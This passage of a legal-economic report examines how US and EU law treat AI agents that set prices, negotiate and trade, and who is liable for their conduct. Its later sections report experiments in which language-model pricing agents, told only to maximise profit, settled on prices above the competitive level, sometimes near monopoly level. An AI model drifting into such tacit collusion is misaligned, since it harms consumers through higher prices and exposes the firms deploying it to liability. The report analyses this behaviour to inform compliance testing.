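# AI agents that price, negotiate and trade: how US and EU law treat them and where the two conflict

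## AI agents that act in markets and the laws that apply to them

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over several steps. It can set prices, send offers and place orders with little human supervision. Companies now let agents price hotel rooms, negotiate with suppliers, book travel and trade shares, and many of those companies do business in both the United States and the European Union. The EU has no dedicated law for agents, as the law firm Steptoe points out, and the main US statute on price-fixing dates from 1890, so judges and officials apply older or more general laws to them. The most important are US antitrust law, EU competition law, the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the EU's AI Act. These laws apply chiefly to the deploying firm, meaning the business that uses an agent in a market under its own authority, and sometimes to the vendor that supplies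 the software.

### From pricing software to agents

No statute defines the term "AI agent". The European Commission, in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, gives a minimum definition on which most people agree: an agent takes in and processes input from its environment and carries out actions that may change that environment. "Agentic AI" is a looser label, often used for several agents working together, and the OECD treats the two terms as related but not interchangeable. Unlike a chatbot, an agent carries out actions itself. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), found that most AI products for consumers had so far worked as tools that support a decision but leave the user to coordinate, monitor and act.

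Pricing software is decades older than AI agents. A typical older tool follows a rule that a person wrote, such as "stay €5 below the hotel across the road", or forecasts demand from past bookings and calculates the rate that should earn the most. In both cases a person chose the formula, and an analyst can usually trace a price back to it. An agent starts from a goal in plain language. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The agent works out the steps, looks up information, writes to other parties and adjusts to their replies and to what it finds. It can also do jobs that older software kept separate, so the agent that sets a room rate can also negotiate it by email.

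Hadfield and Koh compare instructing an agent to writing a contract. Nobody can specify every case in advance, so with AI agents "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". This is awkward for competition law, because price-fixing cases have traditionally depended on what people said to one another and what they meant by it.

Replacing old software can also change which laws apply. The AI Act covers only an "AI system", which must, among other things, infer from its input how to generate outputs. The Commission has issued guidelines on when simpler software falls outside that definition, which Linklaters, another law firm, summarises. A hotel that replaces a fixed-rule tool with an agent may come under the Act for the first time.

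### What agents do in late 2026

In hotel pricing, it is hard to separate tools from agents. The Radisson Hotel Group has a system that looks for lower public rates for its own rooms on Booking.com, Expedia and similar sites and immediately matches them on Radisson's website. It runs at every property worldwide and nobody approves the individual changes, according to Gadget's *Radisson turns to AI for pricing* (2026). However, it can only lower a price to match one already shown on another site. Revenue Agent, from the hotel software vendor Lighthouse, analyses more than three billion data points a day but only recommends actions, which hotel staff carry out. When Lighthouse announced the product, agents that change prices themselves were still in development. Staff approval may be a weaker check than it sounds, though. Hospitality Net's opinion piece *The hotel still owns its price. It just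 stopped setting it* argues that automated pricing is now ordinary and that managers seldom use their power to override it. That is one trade writer's impression, but how often managers override prices could decide a legal case.

*How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) describes firms moving from AI agents that draft, to agents that bargain within set limits, to agents that close deals on their own. Walmart has reached the last stage for frequently bought, low-margin goods, where its system settles replenishment terms with suppliers without human approval. At the shipping company Maersk, a person still signs off on the final deal. The vendor Pactum says its client Honeywell has had more than 2,500 autonomous negotiations.

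In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents running on the company's Claude models bought and sold personal belongings on behalf of 69 employees for one week. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without consulting the people they represented. Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people got a weaker model. On average, sellers with the stronger model earned $2.68 more for the same item and buyers with it paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. People with the weaker model rated their deals just as fair. The participants were volunteers at an AI company trading things like ping-pong balls and old bicycles, so the sums mean little, but it should interest consumer regulators that the people who got worse deals did not notice.

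On the buying side, a connector from the business-travel company Amex GBT lets travellers, and companies' own agents, search for and book flights and hotels inside Claude and applies the employer's travel policy, according to IT Brief UK. The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money* lists new agent payment systems from Stripe, Google and Amazon. Availability is uneven, and *AI agents* (2026), by the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, found in July that shoppers in France could get recommendations from an agent but could not yet buy through one.

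The US broker Robinhood (2026) lets customers connect an AI agent of their choice to a separate account, where it can buy and sell shares without approval of each order. The agent can spend only the money in that account, and the customer can disconnect it at any time. Under Robinhood's disclosures, the customer bears all the risk, and the company states that it does not supervise or audit the agents. Robinhood had 27.7 million customers. The Information reported that they had opened more than 70,000 such accounts by early July and were largely experimenting.

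By December 2026, an agent can take a transaction from the first message to the payment without human involvement. Firms that restrict their agents mostly do so by limiting their authority, with measures such as a spending cap, a short list of goods or a separate account. The deploying firm chooses these limits, and a court or regulator can ask about them.

### Competition law on both sides of the Atlantic

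US antitrust law starts from the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, so a plaintiff must prove an agreement, meaning a meeting of minds between separate businesses. Section 2 forbids a firm to monopolise a market, or try to, by shutting out rivals, but charging a high price is not enough to violate it. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive practices. It can reach conduct that stops short of an agreement, such as an offer to fix prices that a rival turned down. Most states have their own antitrust statutes, and California and New York passed laws aimed at pricing algorithms in 2025. The Justice Department can prosecute price-fixing as a crime and can also sue in civil court. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general bring their own cases,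 and customers who overpaid can sue for three times their loss (treble damages). Nearly all enforcement comes after the conduct, and no federal agency approves a pricing agent before a firm starts using it.

EU competition law rests on two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). Article 101 forbids agreements and concerted practices between undertakings whose object or effect is to restrict competition. An undertaking is an economic entity, which can include a parent company and its subsidiaries. Article 102 forbids dominant undertakings from abusing their position, and unlike section 2 it covers unfairly high prices as well as excluding rivals. The Commission enforces both articles alongside national authorities such as the Autorité de la concurrence and its Danish counterpart, and people who lost money can claim compensation in national courts. Enforcement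 also comes after the conduct, although authorities can act before a case is over. According to the Autorité de la concurrence, the Commission recently imposed interim measures on Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for rival AI assistants.

US and EU law must both distinguish lawful from unlawful ways of reaching the same high price. Suppose two hotels in Lyon each spend €40 on every room they fill and can charge either €100 or €140.

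| Rates that night | Hotel A | Hotel B |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge €100 | 50 rooms, €3,000 profit | 50 rooms, €3,000 profit |
| Both charge €140 | 42 rooms, €4,200 profit | 42 rooms, €4,200 profit |
| A charges €100, B charges €140 | 90 rooms, €5,400 profit | 8 rooms, €800 profit |

If the hotels competed for one night only, each would do better to charge €100, whatever the other did. But they compete every night, and each can see the other's rate online. If A drops to €100, it gains €1,200 that night. B follows the next day, and from then on A earns €1,200 a night less than it did at €140. Undercutting therefore loses money over time, so both stay at €140. This price is supracompetitive, meaning it is above the level (here €100) that competing sellers would reach if each acted independently. Fast software makes undercutting even less profitable. If bookings arrive evenly around the clock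 and B's system matches the cut in an hour, A's gain falls from €1,200 to €50.

Tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices high by watching and responding to one another without communicating, is lawful under both US and EU law. In *Agentic AI* (2026), Prompers, Ford and colleagues, who are lawyers at Linklaters, expect the line between tacit collusion and illegal price signalling to be central to policing agents, and they describe it as difficult to draw. Companies and others who answered the Autorité's public consultation raised the same worry about agents that come to negotiate prices with one another.

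If the two managers settle on €140 over lunch, they have made an agreement that is illegal under both US and EU law. If A's manager instead emails next month's rates to B's manager, who reads them and keeps setting prices, the two may not have agreed on anything. Under EU law this will usually still be a concerted practice, meaning coordination that falls short of an agreement but knowingly replaces the risks of competition with cooperation. A US plaintiff suing under section 1 of the Sherman Act would still have to prove an agreement, and could use the email as evidence.

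Two competing hotels may also take their rates from the same vendor, each knowing that the other does and that the vendor uses both hotels' unpublished bookings. Those bookings are competitively sensitive information, meaning non-public data that would help rivals predict one another's conduct. The arrangement may then be a hub-and-spoke cartel, in which the vendor is the hub, the hotels are the spokes and an understanding between the hotels is the rim. Without that understanding, a US court will tend to treat the arrangement as two ordinary software contracts.

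The label also determines how much a plaintiff has to prove. US courts treat price-fixing among rivals as illegal per se, so once the plaintiff proves the agreement, it need not show harm and the defendant cannot justify the conduct. Most other restraints fall under the "rule of reason", which requires the plaintiff to show harm to competition and lets the defendant respond with evidence of benefits. The EU's near-equivalent of the per se rule is the restriction "by object", an arrangement so harmful by its nature that the authority need not prove its effects. Unlike the US per se rule, Article 101(3) lets a firm argue that its arrangement brings efficiencies and passes a fair share of them to consumers, though this argument has almost no chance of saving a plain price cartel.

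### The DMA and the AI Act

The DMA sets duties in advance for gatekeepers, large platform companies that the Commission has designated. The usual test is at least €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover or a market value of at least €75 billion, together with a platform service that has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, Meta and Microsoft are among those designated. A gatekeeper may not rank its own services above a rival's, for instance, or forbid a hotel to offer cheaper rooms elsewhere. It must also provide interoperability for certain functions, meaning technical access that lets other companies' products use them. The Commission enforces these duties and does not have to show that a breach hurt anyone.

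The EU's AI Act is closer to product-safety law, and a company's duties under it depend on its role. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. The Act does not name agents, but the European Commission considers them already covered by its definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models. The Act forbids some practices, including harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. Since 2 August 2026 it has also required transparency from agents that deal with people or generate content. Heavier duties for "high-risk" systems take effect on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. National authorities supervise most systems, while the Commission's AI Office supervises the general-purpose models on which agents usually run. The Act is meant to apply before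 harm occurs, when a system is designed or put to use. It does not limit how high a price may be, so an agent could comply with the Act and still be part of a cartel.

### An invented hotel group

Suppose a US hotel group has a worldwide turnover of €18 billion and hotels in New Jersey, Nevada, France and Denmark. It uses one agent to set room rates and to negotiate corporate rates with the agents of travel buyers, such as a company that needs rooms for 200 of its staff. The same agent hedges the group's energy and currency costs by buying contracts that pay out if electricity prices rise or if the dollar moves against the euro and the Danish krone.

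US antitrust law applies to the group's room rates in New Jersey and Nevada, where guests have already sued hotels over shared pricing software. EU competition law, under Articles 101 and 102, applies to its rates in France and Denmark, and a fine can reach 10% of the whole group's worldwide turnover, or €1.8 billion. The group is not a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act because it sells only its own rooms, but it depends on companies that are gatekeepers. When its agent deals with a human travel manager instead of a buyer's agent, the AI Act's transparency rules apply to the conversation. The group's hedging also falls under financial-market law, which is outside the four bodies of law and has its own regulators.

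Using one agent both to negotiate and to set prices is convenient, but it could cause much of the legal trouble. While bargaining, a buyer's agent may mention an unpublished rate that the hotel next door has just offered. A human sales team could keep that rate to itself, but an agent that does both jobs has the rate when it sets the next day's prices.

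## Which laws reach an agent, and who answers for it

The hypothetical hotel group runs its agent on one server in Virginia, but the server's location has little effect on which laws apply. US and EU competition law apply based on where prices affect buyers, the DMA based on where a platform's users are, and the AI Act partly based on where people use a system's output. So the group has to look at the agent's sales and conversations to work out which laws apply. It then has to establish who is legally responsible for the agent's conduct, because the agent itself cannot be sued or fined.

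### US antitrust law and sales abroad

In 1909 the US Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply to conduct in foreign countries. In 1982 Congress passed the Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act (FTAIA), which appears in the U.S. Code (2024) as *Conduct involving trade or commerce with foreign nations*. By 1993 the Court was applying the Sherman Act to foreign conduct that harmed competition in the United States, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* recounts.

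Under the FTAIA, the Sherman Act applies as usual to conduct involving imports into the United States. It applies to other foreign trade only if the conduct has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on American domestic or import trade, or on the business of an American exporter. That effect must also give rise to the plaintiff's claim, so a buyer whose loss abroad is unconnected with it cannot sue under the Act.

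The leading decision is the US Supreme Court's *Empagran* (2004). Vitamin makers had fixed prices worldwide, raising them in the United States and, independently, in countries such as Ecuador. The Court concluded that a buyer in the United States could sue but a buyer in Ecuador could not, mainly out of respect for other countries' authority over their own markets. Even countries that agree price-fixing is wrong "disagree dramatically about appropriate remedies", and Germany, Canada and Japan had objected to US treble damages for purchases made abroad. Germany and Canada added that such suits would make cartel members less willing to confess to local authorities.

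*Empagran* assumed that the foreign and American price rises were independent, so it left open what happens when one causes the other. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered that question in January 2026 in a suit by the hard-drive maker Seagate against a supplier, NHK Spring. According to Wolters Kluwer's *How Far Is Too Far?*, Seagate argues that price-fixing raised the prices it negotiated in the United States, and that those prices directly determined what its foreign subsidiaries paid. The court found the theory potentially viable and sent the case back for a ruling on whether there was enough evidence of causation. NHK Spring (2026) then asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, arguing that no court had ever gone so far. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026), in a brief supporting the petition, objected that a rule based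 on where the parties negotiate contains no principle that would limit its reach and encourages plaintiffs to seek out US courts.

AI agents make that objection more serious, because it is unclear where two programs negotiate. Suppose the group's agent in Virginia agrees a rate for rooms in Lyon with a German buyer's agent that runs on a server in Oregon. A lawyer could say the talks took place in the United States. That alone should not be enough, since Seagate's theory also requires an American price that determined the foreign one. But a worldwide corporate rate could meet that requirement. Suppose the agent agrees $200 a night for New Jersey and sets Lyon at 90% of that, or $180. If a cartel has pushed the New Jersey rate up to $220, the buyer pays $198 in Lyon and can trace the extra $18 to an American price. The group could reduce this risk by having the agent price each country separately.

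The same court is considering another case about US-run software that sells abroad. A Canadian who bought apps on Google's Canadian platform sued Google under the Sherman Act and lost in the trial court. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Urges Ninth Circuit to Reject Canadian Plaintiff's Attempt* (2026) that the FTAIA bars the suit.

A US court also needs jurisdiction over the defendant, even if the statute covers the defendant's conduct. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Personal Jurisdiction in Federal Antitrust Litigation Post-Fuld* describes a price-fixing suit in which a judge reconsidered jurisdiction over two foreign chemical companies after a 2025 Supreme Court decision, and again dismissed the claims. A European vendor could also try to argue that the court lacks jurisdiction, but the hotel group could not, because it is a US company.

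### EU law and conduct outside the EU

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) laid down the "implementation" test in *Wood Pulp* (1988). Pulp producers from outside the Community had coordinated the prices they charged buyers inside it, and argued that they had done so outside it. The court held that the place where they implemented the agreement was decisive. It did not matter whether they sold through subsidiaries, agents or branches in the Community.

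In *Intel* (C-413/14 P, 2017) the CJEU accepted a second route, the "qualified effects" test, under which EU law also applies if it is foreseeable that conduct will have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU. Intel had objected to the Commission's reliance on its deals with the Chinese computer maker Lenovo for chips to be delivered in China. The court held that probable effects are enough and that a firm's strategy must be assessed as a whole, so Intel could not exclude the Chinese deals.

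Those words are close to the FTAIA's, but the Commission can impose a fine without an injured buyer, so it has no equivalent of the "gives rise to a claim" condition. The implementation test is enough to reach the hotel group. The group sells rooms in France and Denmark, and if it coordinated those rates with a rival, it would implement the agreement there, wherever the computer was.

Under Article 1, the DMA covers platform services that a gatekeeper offers to business users established in the EU, or to end users established or located there. It applies wherever the gatekeeper is based and whatever law its contracts name. The group's French and Danish hotels can therefore rely on Booking's duties when an agent in Virginia manages their listings. It is less clear whether an agent can be a platform service under the DMA. The statutory list includes "virtual assistants", but Hogan Lovells'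 *AI agents under antitrust* (June 2026) finds the category arguably too narrow for agents that do more than connect a user to other services. The law firm also notes that the Commission is monitoring whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants or add a new category.

Article 2 of the AI Act has the longest reach of the four. It covers providers that place systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, and deployers established or located in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used inside it. A recital limits this to output intended for use there. If the New Jersey sales office has the agent email an offer to a travel manager in Copenhagen, the email is output intended for use in the EU, even though the rooms are in New Jersey.

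| Law | What brings the Virginia agent under it |
|---|---|
| US antitrust law | The group sells rooms in New Jersey and Nevada |
| EU competition law | The group sells rooms in France and Denmark |
| DMA | The agent sells through Booking, which owes duties to the group's EU hotels |
| AI Act | EU subsidiaries use the agent, and people in the EU receive its messages |

Moving the server to Ireland would leave all four rows as they are.

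### Employees, subsidiaries and software

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that current law treats AI as property, so it holds no rights, bears no duties and cannot be a defendant. A plaintiff or an authority has to find a person or company behind it to hold responsible.

Under the US doctrine of respondeat superior, an employer answers for what its human employees do within the scope of their jobs, even when they disobey instructions. In 1972 the Ninth Circuit upheld the criminal conviction of Hilton Hotels under the Sherman Act. Hotels in Portland, Oregon, had agreed to favour suppliers that paid towards a fund to attract conventions and to buy less from those that did not. Hilton's purchasing agent threatened a supplier with loss of business although his managers had told him to stay out of the boycott. The court held that neither company policy nor express instructions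 protected Hilton from liability. In *Hydrolevel* (1982) the Supreme Court applied a similar rule to non-employees, holding an engineering society liable for antitrust violations by volunteers who appeared to act with its authority.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which US courts often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, which cannot be an agent in the legal sense. On that view, a court need not impute the program's conduct to the firm, as it would an employee's, because the conduct is already the firm's own. If a hotel group told its AI agent to obey antitrust law, that instruction would not excuse the group, whether a court treated the program as an instrument or like an employee.

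EU competition law applies to undertakings. An undertaking includes its employees and any subsidiaries that do not decide their own conduct on the market. An employer answers for its employees even if no manager knew what they were doing. In *Akzo Nobel* (C-97/08 P, 2009), the CJEU held that if a parent owns all the shares in a subsidiary, the Commission may presume that the parent exercises decisive influence over it and hold the two jointly liable. The parent can avoid this by proving that the subsidiary acted independently, but parents rarely succeed. Since *Sumal* (2021), people who lost money to a cartel can sometimes also sue a subsidiary for its parent's infringement.

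Under US law, a parent is not liable for its subsidiary merely because it owns the shares. A plaintiff has to show that the parent took part itself or that the subsidiary's separate existence was a sham. This difference from EU law matters a lot for a hotel group that lets each hotel set its own rates. It matters less when the head office configures one agent to price every hotel, because the head office is then taking part in the pricing.

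### When the agent comes from an outside vendor

Many hotels will get their agent from a vendor that also works for their rivals. The closest EU authority on this situation is *VM Remonts* (C-542/14), which concerned school food.

Three companies bid to supply food to educational establishments in the Latvian city of Jūrmala. One of them, Pārtikas kompānija, set its own prices and sent its draft bid to a legal adviser, which passed the work to a subcontractor, MMD lietas. Without telling Pārtikas, MMD lietas was also preparing the other two bids, and one of its employees used the Pārtikas draft as the template. The second bid came out about 5% below the Pārtikas price and the third about 5% below the second. The Latvian competition authority fined all three companies. A regional court cleared Pārtikas, and the Latvian Supreme Court asked the CJEU whether a firm is liable for an outside provider's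 conduct when the firm's managers neither knew of it nor agreed to it. The collusion was too local for Article 101 to apply, but the CJEU answered because Latvian law follows the EU rule.

The Latvian government argued that firms must choose outside help as carefully as they choose employees, because otherwise they could infringe competition law through third parties without risk. Italy thought Pārtikas had been negligent because it had not forbidden its provider to work for rival bidders. The Commission argued that a client should be liable for acts within the tasks it had assigned, or for conduct that it knew of and did not publicly disown. Under that test Pārtikas would probably have avoided liability, since MMD lietas was only preparing documents and had no authority to deal with the other bidders.

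The *Opinion of Advocate General Wathelet delivered on 3 December 2015*, which advised the court in the case, proposed a stricter rule. A client would be presumed liable unless it could show that it had been unaware of the infringement and had taken every necessary precaution. It would have to show that it had taken care in choosing the provider, defining the job and monitoring the work, and that once it learned of the infringement it had publicly distanced itself or reported it.

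The CJEU rejected that presumption in July 2016. It held that a provider that sells its services independently is a separate undertaking, so its acts do not automatically count as the client's. The client is liable only if one of three conditions is met:

- The provider was in fact working under the client's direction or control.
- The client knew what its competitors and the provider were aiming at, and intended to contribute.
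- The client could reasonably have foreseen their anti-competitive acts and was prepared to accept the risk.

A client meets the second condition if it uses the provider to pass sensitive information to competitors, or tacitly consents to the provider doing so, but not if the provider uses the information without its knowledge.

The test for control resembles the one for subsidiaries, according to Steptoe. Authorities examine the organisational, economic and legal links between the two companies, and whether the provider had any real freedom in how it did the work. A vendor that sells one standard product to hundreds of hotels has plenty of freedom, so a single hotel will seldom control it.

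In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission compares a pricing algorithm to an employee, or to a consultant working under the firm's "direction or control", and concludes that the firm is liable for the prices the algorithm sets. The comparison fits a program that the hotel group configures and can switch off, but it fits less well if the vendor hosts the agent, retrains it and feeds it other hotels' bookings, because the group then controls little beyond its own settings. The guidelines also do not bind the EU courts. If the vendor secretly used the group's unpublished rates to set prices for the hotel next door, the group would be in much the same position as Pārtikas.

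Sanchez-Graells, in *CJEU rejected AG Wathelet's proposal for vicarious liability for agent's behaviour*, concludes that the remaining condition, foreseeable risk, can never sensibly apply. The CJEU adapted it from *Anic*, where the company had attended cartel meetings and could predict from them what the others would do. A client that attends no meetings and knows nothing of the collusion has no basis for such a prediction, so it is speculation to say that the client should have foreseen it.

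Users of pricing software often have some basis for foreseeing anticompetitive conduct. A vendor's contract may allow it to pool clients' data, and its advertising may promise rates informed by what competitors are charging. A hotel that signs up after reading this is much better placed to foresee such conduct than Pārtikas was. The foreseeability condition, which Sanchez-Graells found empty for a consultant, could therefore be the most important one for a vendor's agent. The CJEU had already relied on knowledge in a similar way in *Eturas*, where travel agencies that knew of a booking platform's message capping discounts could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice.

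### The vendor's own liability

The vendor cannot defend itself by arguing that it sells no hotel rooms. *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (CJEU, 2015) concerned a Zurich consultancy that had helped makers of heat stabilisers, chemicals used in plastics, run two cartels. For a fee, it organised and attended their meetings, supplied sales data and offered to mediate disputes between members. The Commission fined it €174,000 for each cartel. AC-Treuhand argued that Article 101 (then Article 81) covers only firms that restrict their own conduct on the affected market. The court found no support for this in the wording, and said such a reading would prevent authorities from stopping firms that actively help a cartel from outside the market.

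The court also relied on the consultancy's full knowledge of what its clients were doing. The Commission must show that a facilitator meant to contribute to the common aim, and that it either knew of the others' conduct or could have foreseen it and accepted the risk. A vendor that designs a product to keep competing hotels' rates in line would face a serious risk of liability. The company that supplies the general-purpose AI model used in that product would normally be too far removed to be liable, unless it learned what the vendor was doing and kept helping.

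Steptoe expected the two judgments to lead to "finger-pointing" between clients and service providers. A vendor can blame the hotel's instructions, and the hotel can blame the vendor's design. An authority can pursue both, so their contract should record who chose the agent's goal, which data it could use and who could stop it.

### Contracts that software makes

Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every US state except New York has adopted, provides that electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. Under the official comments, whoever employs a tool is responsible for its results. The drafters had in mind programs that follow preset rules, but they foresaw that later programs might act autonomously and left courts room to adapt. The Act also sometimes lets an individual who makes a mistake while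 dealing with an electronic agent undo the transaction if the agent gave no chance to correct the error. The firm using the agent has no such right.

The EU has no general contract law. The E-Commerce Directive requires member states to allow electronic contracts, and national law decides whom they bind. In a 2012 case about an online flight booking, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a customer's declaration means what a human recipient could reasonably take it to mean, however the booking computer processed it. Under the Danish Contracts Act, a mistaken offer does not bind the person who made it if the other side realised the mistake or should have. So if the group's agent offers a Copenhagen room at 90 kroner instead of the intended 900, the buyer probably cannot insist on the price. An offer of 800 kroner that the group merely regrets would bind it.

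The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law took a similar approach in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the Model Law attributes a system's actions to the person who uses the system to perform them. An optional article protects that person from actions they could not reasonably have expected, if the other side knew or should have known that they did not expect them. The Model Law has legal force only in countries that enact it.

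### What product liability law leaves out

The new EU Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for a defect without proof of fault, and courts can presume the defect or the causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, property damage or data loss, with exclusions for things used purely for business. The directive does not cover pure economic loss, so it does not help a guest who paid €140 for a €100 room, and a company that buys travel cannot claim at all.

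The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue a person or company whose fault had led an AI system to cause harm. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, a presumption that the fault had caused the harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so fault-based claims still depend on national rules. The overcharged guest has a better claim under the EU's 2014 directive on competition damages, which guarantees full compensation and presumes that cartels cause harm, but must first establish an infringement of competition law.

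### The defence that the agent decided

In a 2024 small claim, Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay.

Mukherjee and Chang think a subtler way of avoiding liability could work. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The usual theories of copyright liability are all hard to apply, because the user gave a lawful, general instruction, did not know about the copying and could not supervise it. A hotel manager who tells an agent to "maximise revenue" is in a similar position. Mukherjee and Chang propose examining how the system works and treating its goals as evidence of intent,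 its predictions as evidence of foresight and its safeguards as evidence of care. The OECD similarly recommends that authorities consider whether a firm could reasonably have predicted or prevented what its algorithm did.

The defence looks weak in EU competition law. The Commission can fine negligent as well as intentional infringements, and it treats a firm's algorithm as under the firm's control. A firm does better to dispute the alleged conduct than its responsibility for it, for instance by showing that its agent only watched public prices and never had contact with a rival.

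In the United States, the defence does not relieve a firm of responsibility, but it may defeat the claim that there was an agreement. Section 1 requires a meeting of minds, and two programs that each learn to keep prices high have arguably had none. The case is harder if the two agents exchange messages and settle on €140 without any human reading them. A plaintiff could argue that if two companies can form a binding contract without any human knowing its terms, they can form an illegal agreement the same way. The companies would reply that section 14 covers only how contracts are formed and cannot supply the conscious commitment that antitrust law requires. The plaintiff has the better argument if a firm authorised its agent to bargain with rivals, and a weaker one if the agent was authorised only to set prices. A criminal prosecutor would also have to prove intent, which is much harder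 if nobody at either firm knew.

The AI Act and the DMA leave the least room for the defence that the agent made the decision. A deployer has duties under the AI Act because it uses the system under its own authority, and a gatekeeper has duties under the DMA because it has been designated as one, so neither set of duties depends on who made a particular decision. If an agent ranks Booking's own services above a rival's, Booking has breached its duty whether or not any employee intended it.

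## Testing whether a pricing agent colludes

The hotel group will usually be responsible for its agent's prices whether or not anyone foresaw them, so it has good reason to test before release how the agent behaves towards competitors. It can do this in a simulated market, where the agent sets prices hundreds of times against other agents. Economists have run many such experiments, but nearly all used agents that could see one another's prices and could not communicate, so researchers know far less about agents that can. The law is much stricter about contact between rivals than about tacit collusion, so a useful test covers both.

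### The simulated market

Most of these experiments use a market from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). In each round, all sellers set their prices at the same time, and a formula called a demand function turns those prices into sales for each seller. The agents usually see everyone's prices and their own sales and profit, but never the formula.

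Suppose four similar hotels compete for 1,000 travellers a night and spend €50 on each occupied room. The formula gives each hotel a weight of e^((100 − price)/12.5) and gives staying at home a weight of 1. A hotel's share of the travellers is its weight divided by the sum of all five weights. If every hotel charges €90, each has a weight of e^0.8, or 2.23, and the five weights add up to 9.90. Each hotel then gets 22.5% of the travellers, or 225 guests, and earns €40 on each, for a nightly profit of €9,000.

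At the competitive price, €66.60 in this market, no hotel can earn more by changing its own price alone. Economists call this the Nash equilibrium. The monopoly price, €102.70, is what a single owner of all four hotels would charge. The profit-gain index shows where the observed profit lies between the two:

profit-gain index = (observed profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

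| Price at all four hotels | Guests per hotel | Profit per hotel | Profit-gain index |
|---|---|---|---|
| €66.60 (competitive) | 246 | €4,100 | 0 |
| €90 | 225 | €9,000 | 0.82 |
| €102.70 (monopoly) | 191 | €10,100 | 1 |
| €150 | 17 | €1,700 | −0.40 |

At €150, guests pay more than twice the competitive price, yet the index is negative, as it would be in a price war. A tester who reports only the index would mistake this market for a very competitive one, so reports need to include the price too.

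High prices are also hard to sustain. If one hotel cuts its rate from €102.70 to €75, its earnings that night rise from €10,100 to €17,100, while each other hotel's fall to about €3,900. A high price therefore lasts only if the hotels fear retaliation or fail to notice that a cut would earn them more.

### From trial and error to language models

Calvano and colleagues tested Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of how well each price has worked in each situation and updates it by trial and error. Pairs of these programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one cut its price, the other cut too, and afterwards both returned to the high price. Other economists dispute how much of this behavior is strategic, and some have shown that similar prices can arise when programs stop trying new prices too early.

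Q-learning is also slow. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) counted their Q-learning programs as trained only after the programs' preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. A hotel that changed its rates every hour would need more than eleven years to complete that many rounds.

Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer gave agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 a plain instruction to maximise long-run profit, a record of the last 100 rounds and each agent's notes to itself. They tested two prompts, running 21 two-seller markets of 300 rounds for each. Neither prompt mentioned collusion, but both led to prices above the competitive level. The prompt that told agents not to undermine profitability led to prices near the monopoly level and sometimes above it. Prices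 were clearly lower under the other prompt, which pointed out that a lower price would sell more.

They also reset finished markets to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with text expressing concern about a price war. The agent then charged more than it had the first time, which is good evidence that the notes affect the price.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Changing the prompt's wording moved prices in the same direction, but prices were lower under both prompts. Under the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price and about 5% above the monopoly price. Under the second, 29% ended above the competitive price. A firm therefore cannot rely on someone else's results for a different model.

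### Goals, data and instructions

Keppo and colleagues start from the theory of how patient sellers must be to keep a high price going. Patience here is the value of a euro earned next round as a fraction of a euro earned now. If sellers respond to any cut by returning to the competitive price for good, the high price survives only if each seller's patience is at least:

(profit from undercutting − profit at the high price) ÷ (profit from undercutting − profit at the competitive price)

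For the two Lyon hotels that could charge €100 or €140, this threshold is (5,400 − 4,200) ÷ (5,400 − 3,000), or 0.5. If a hotel detects only one in four of its rival's price cuts, the rival's threshold rises to 0.8. Real hotels value tomorrow's euro almost as much as today's, so if a pricing agent is impatient, that is mostly because of its instructions.

The experiments broadly followed the theory. With two patient agents, both running on an open model from DeepSeek, prices settled 22% above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10% when one agent was told to care only about the current round, and to about zero when both were. It was 7% when both agents were patient but one could not see its rival's past prices. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini followed the same pattern with higher prices: 57% above the competitive level for two patient agents, 36% for a patient and an impatient one, and 42% for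 two patient agents when one could not see its rival's past prices.

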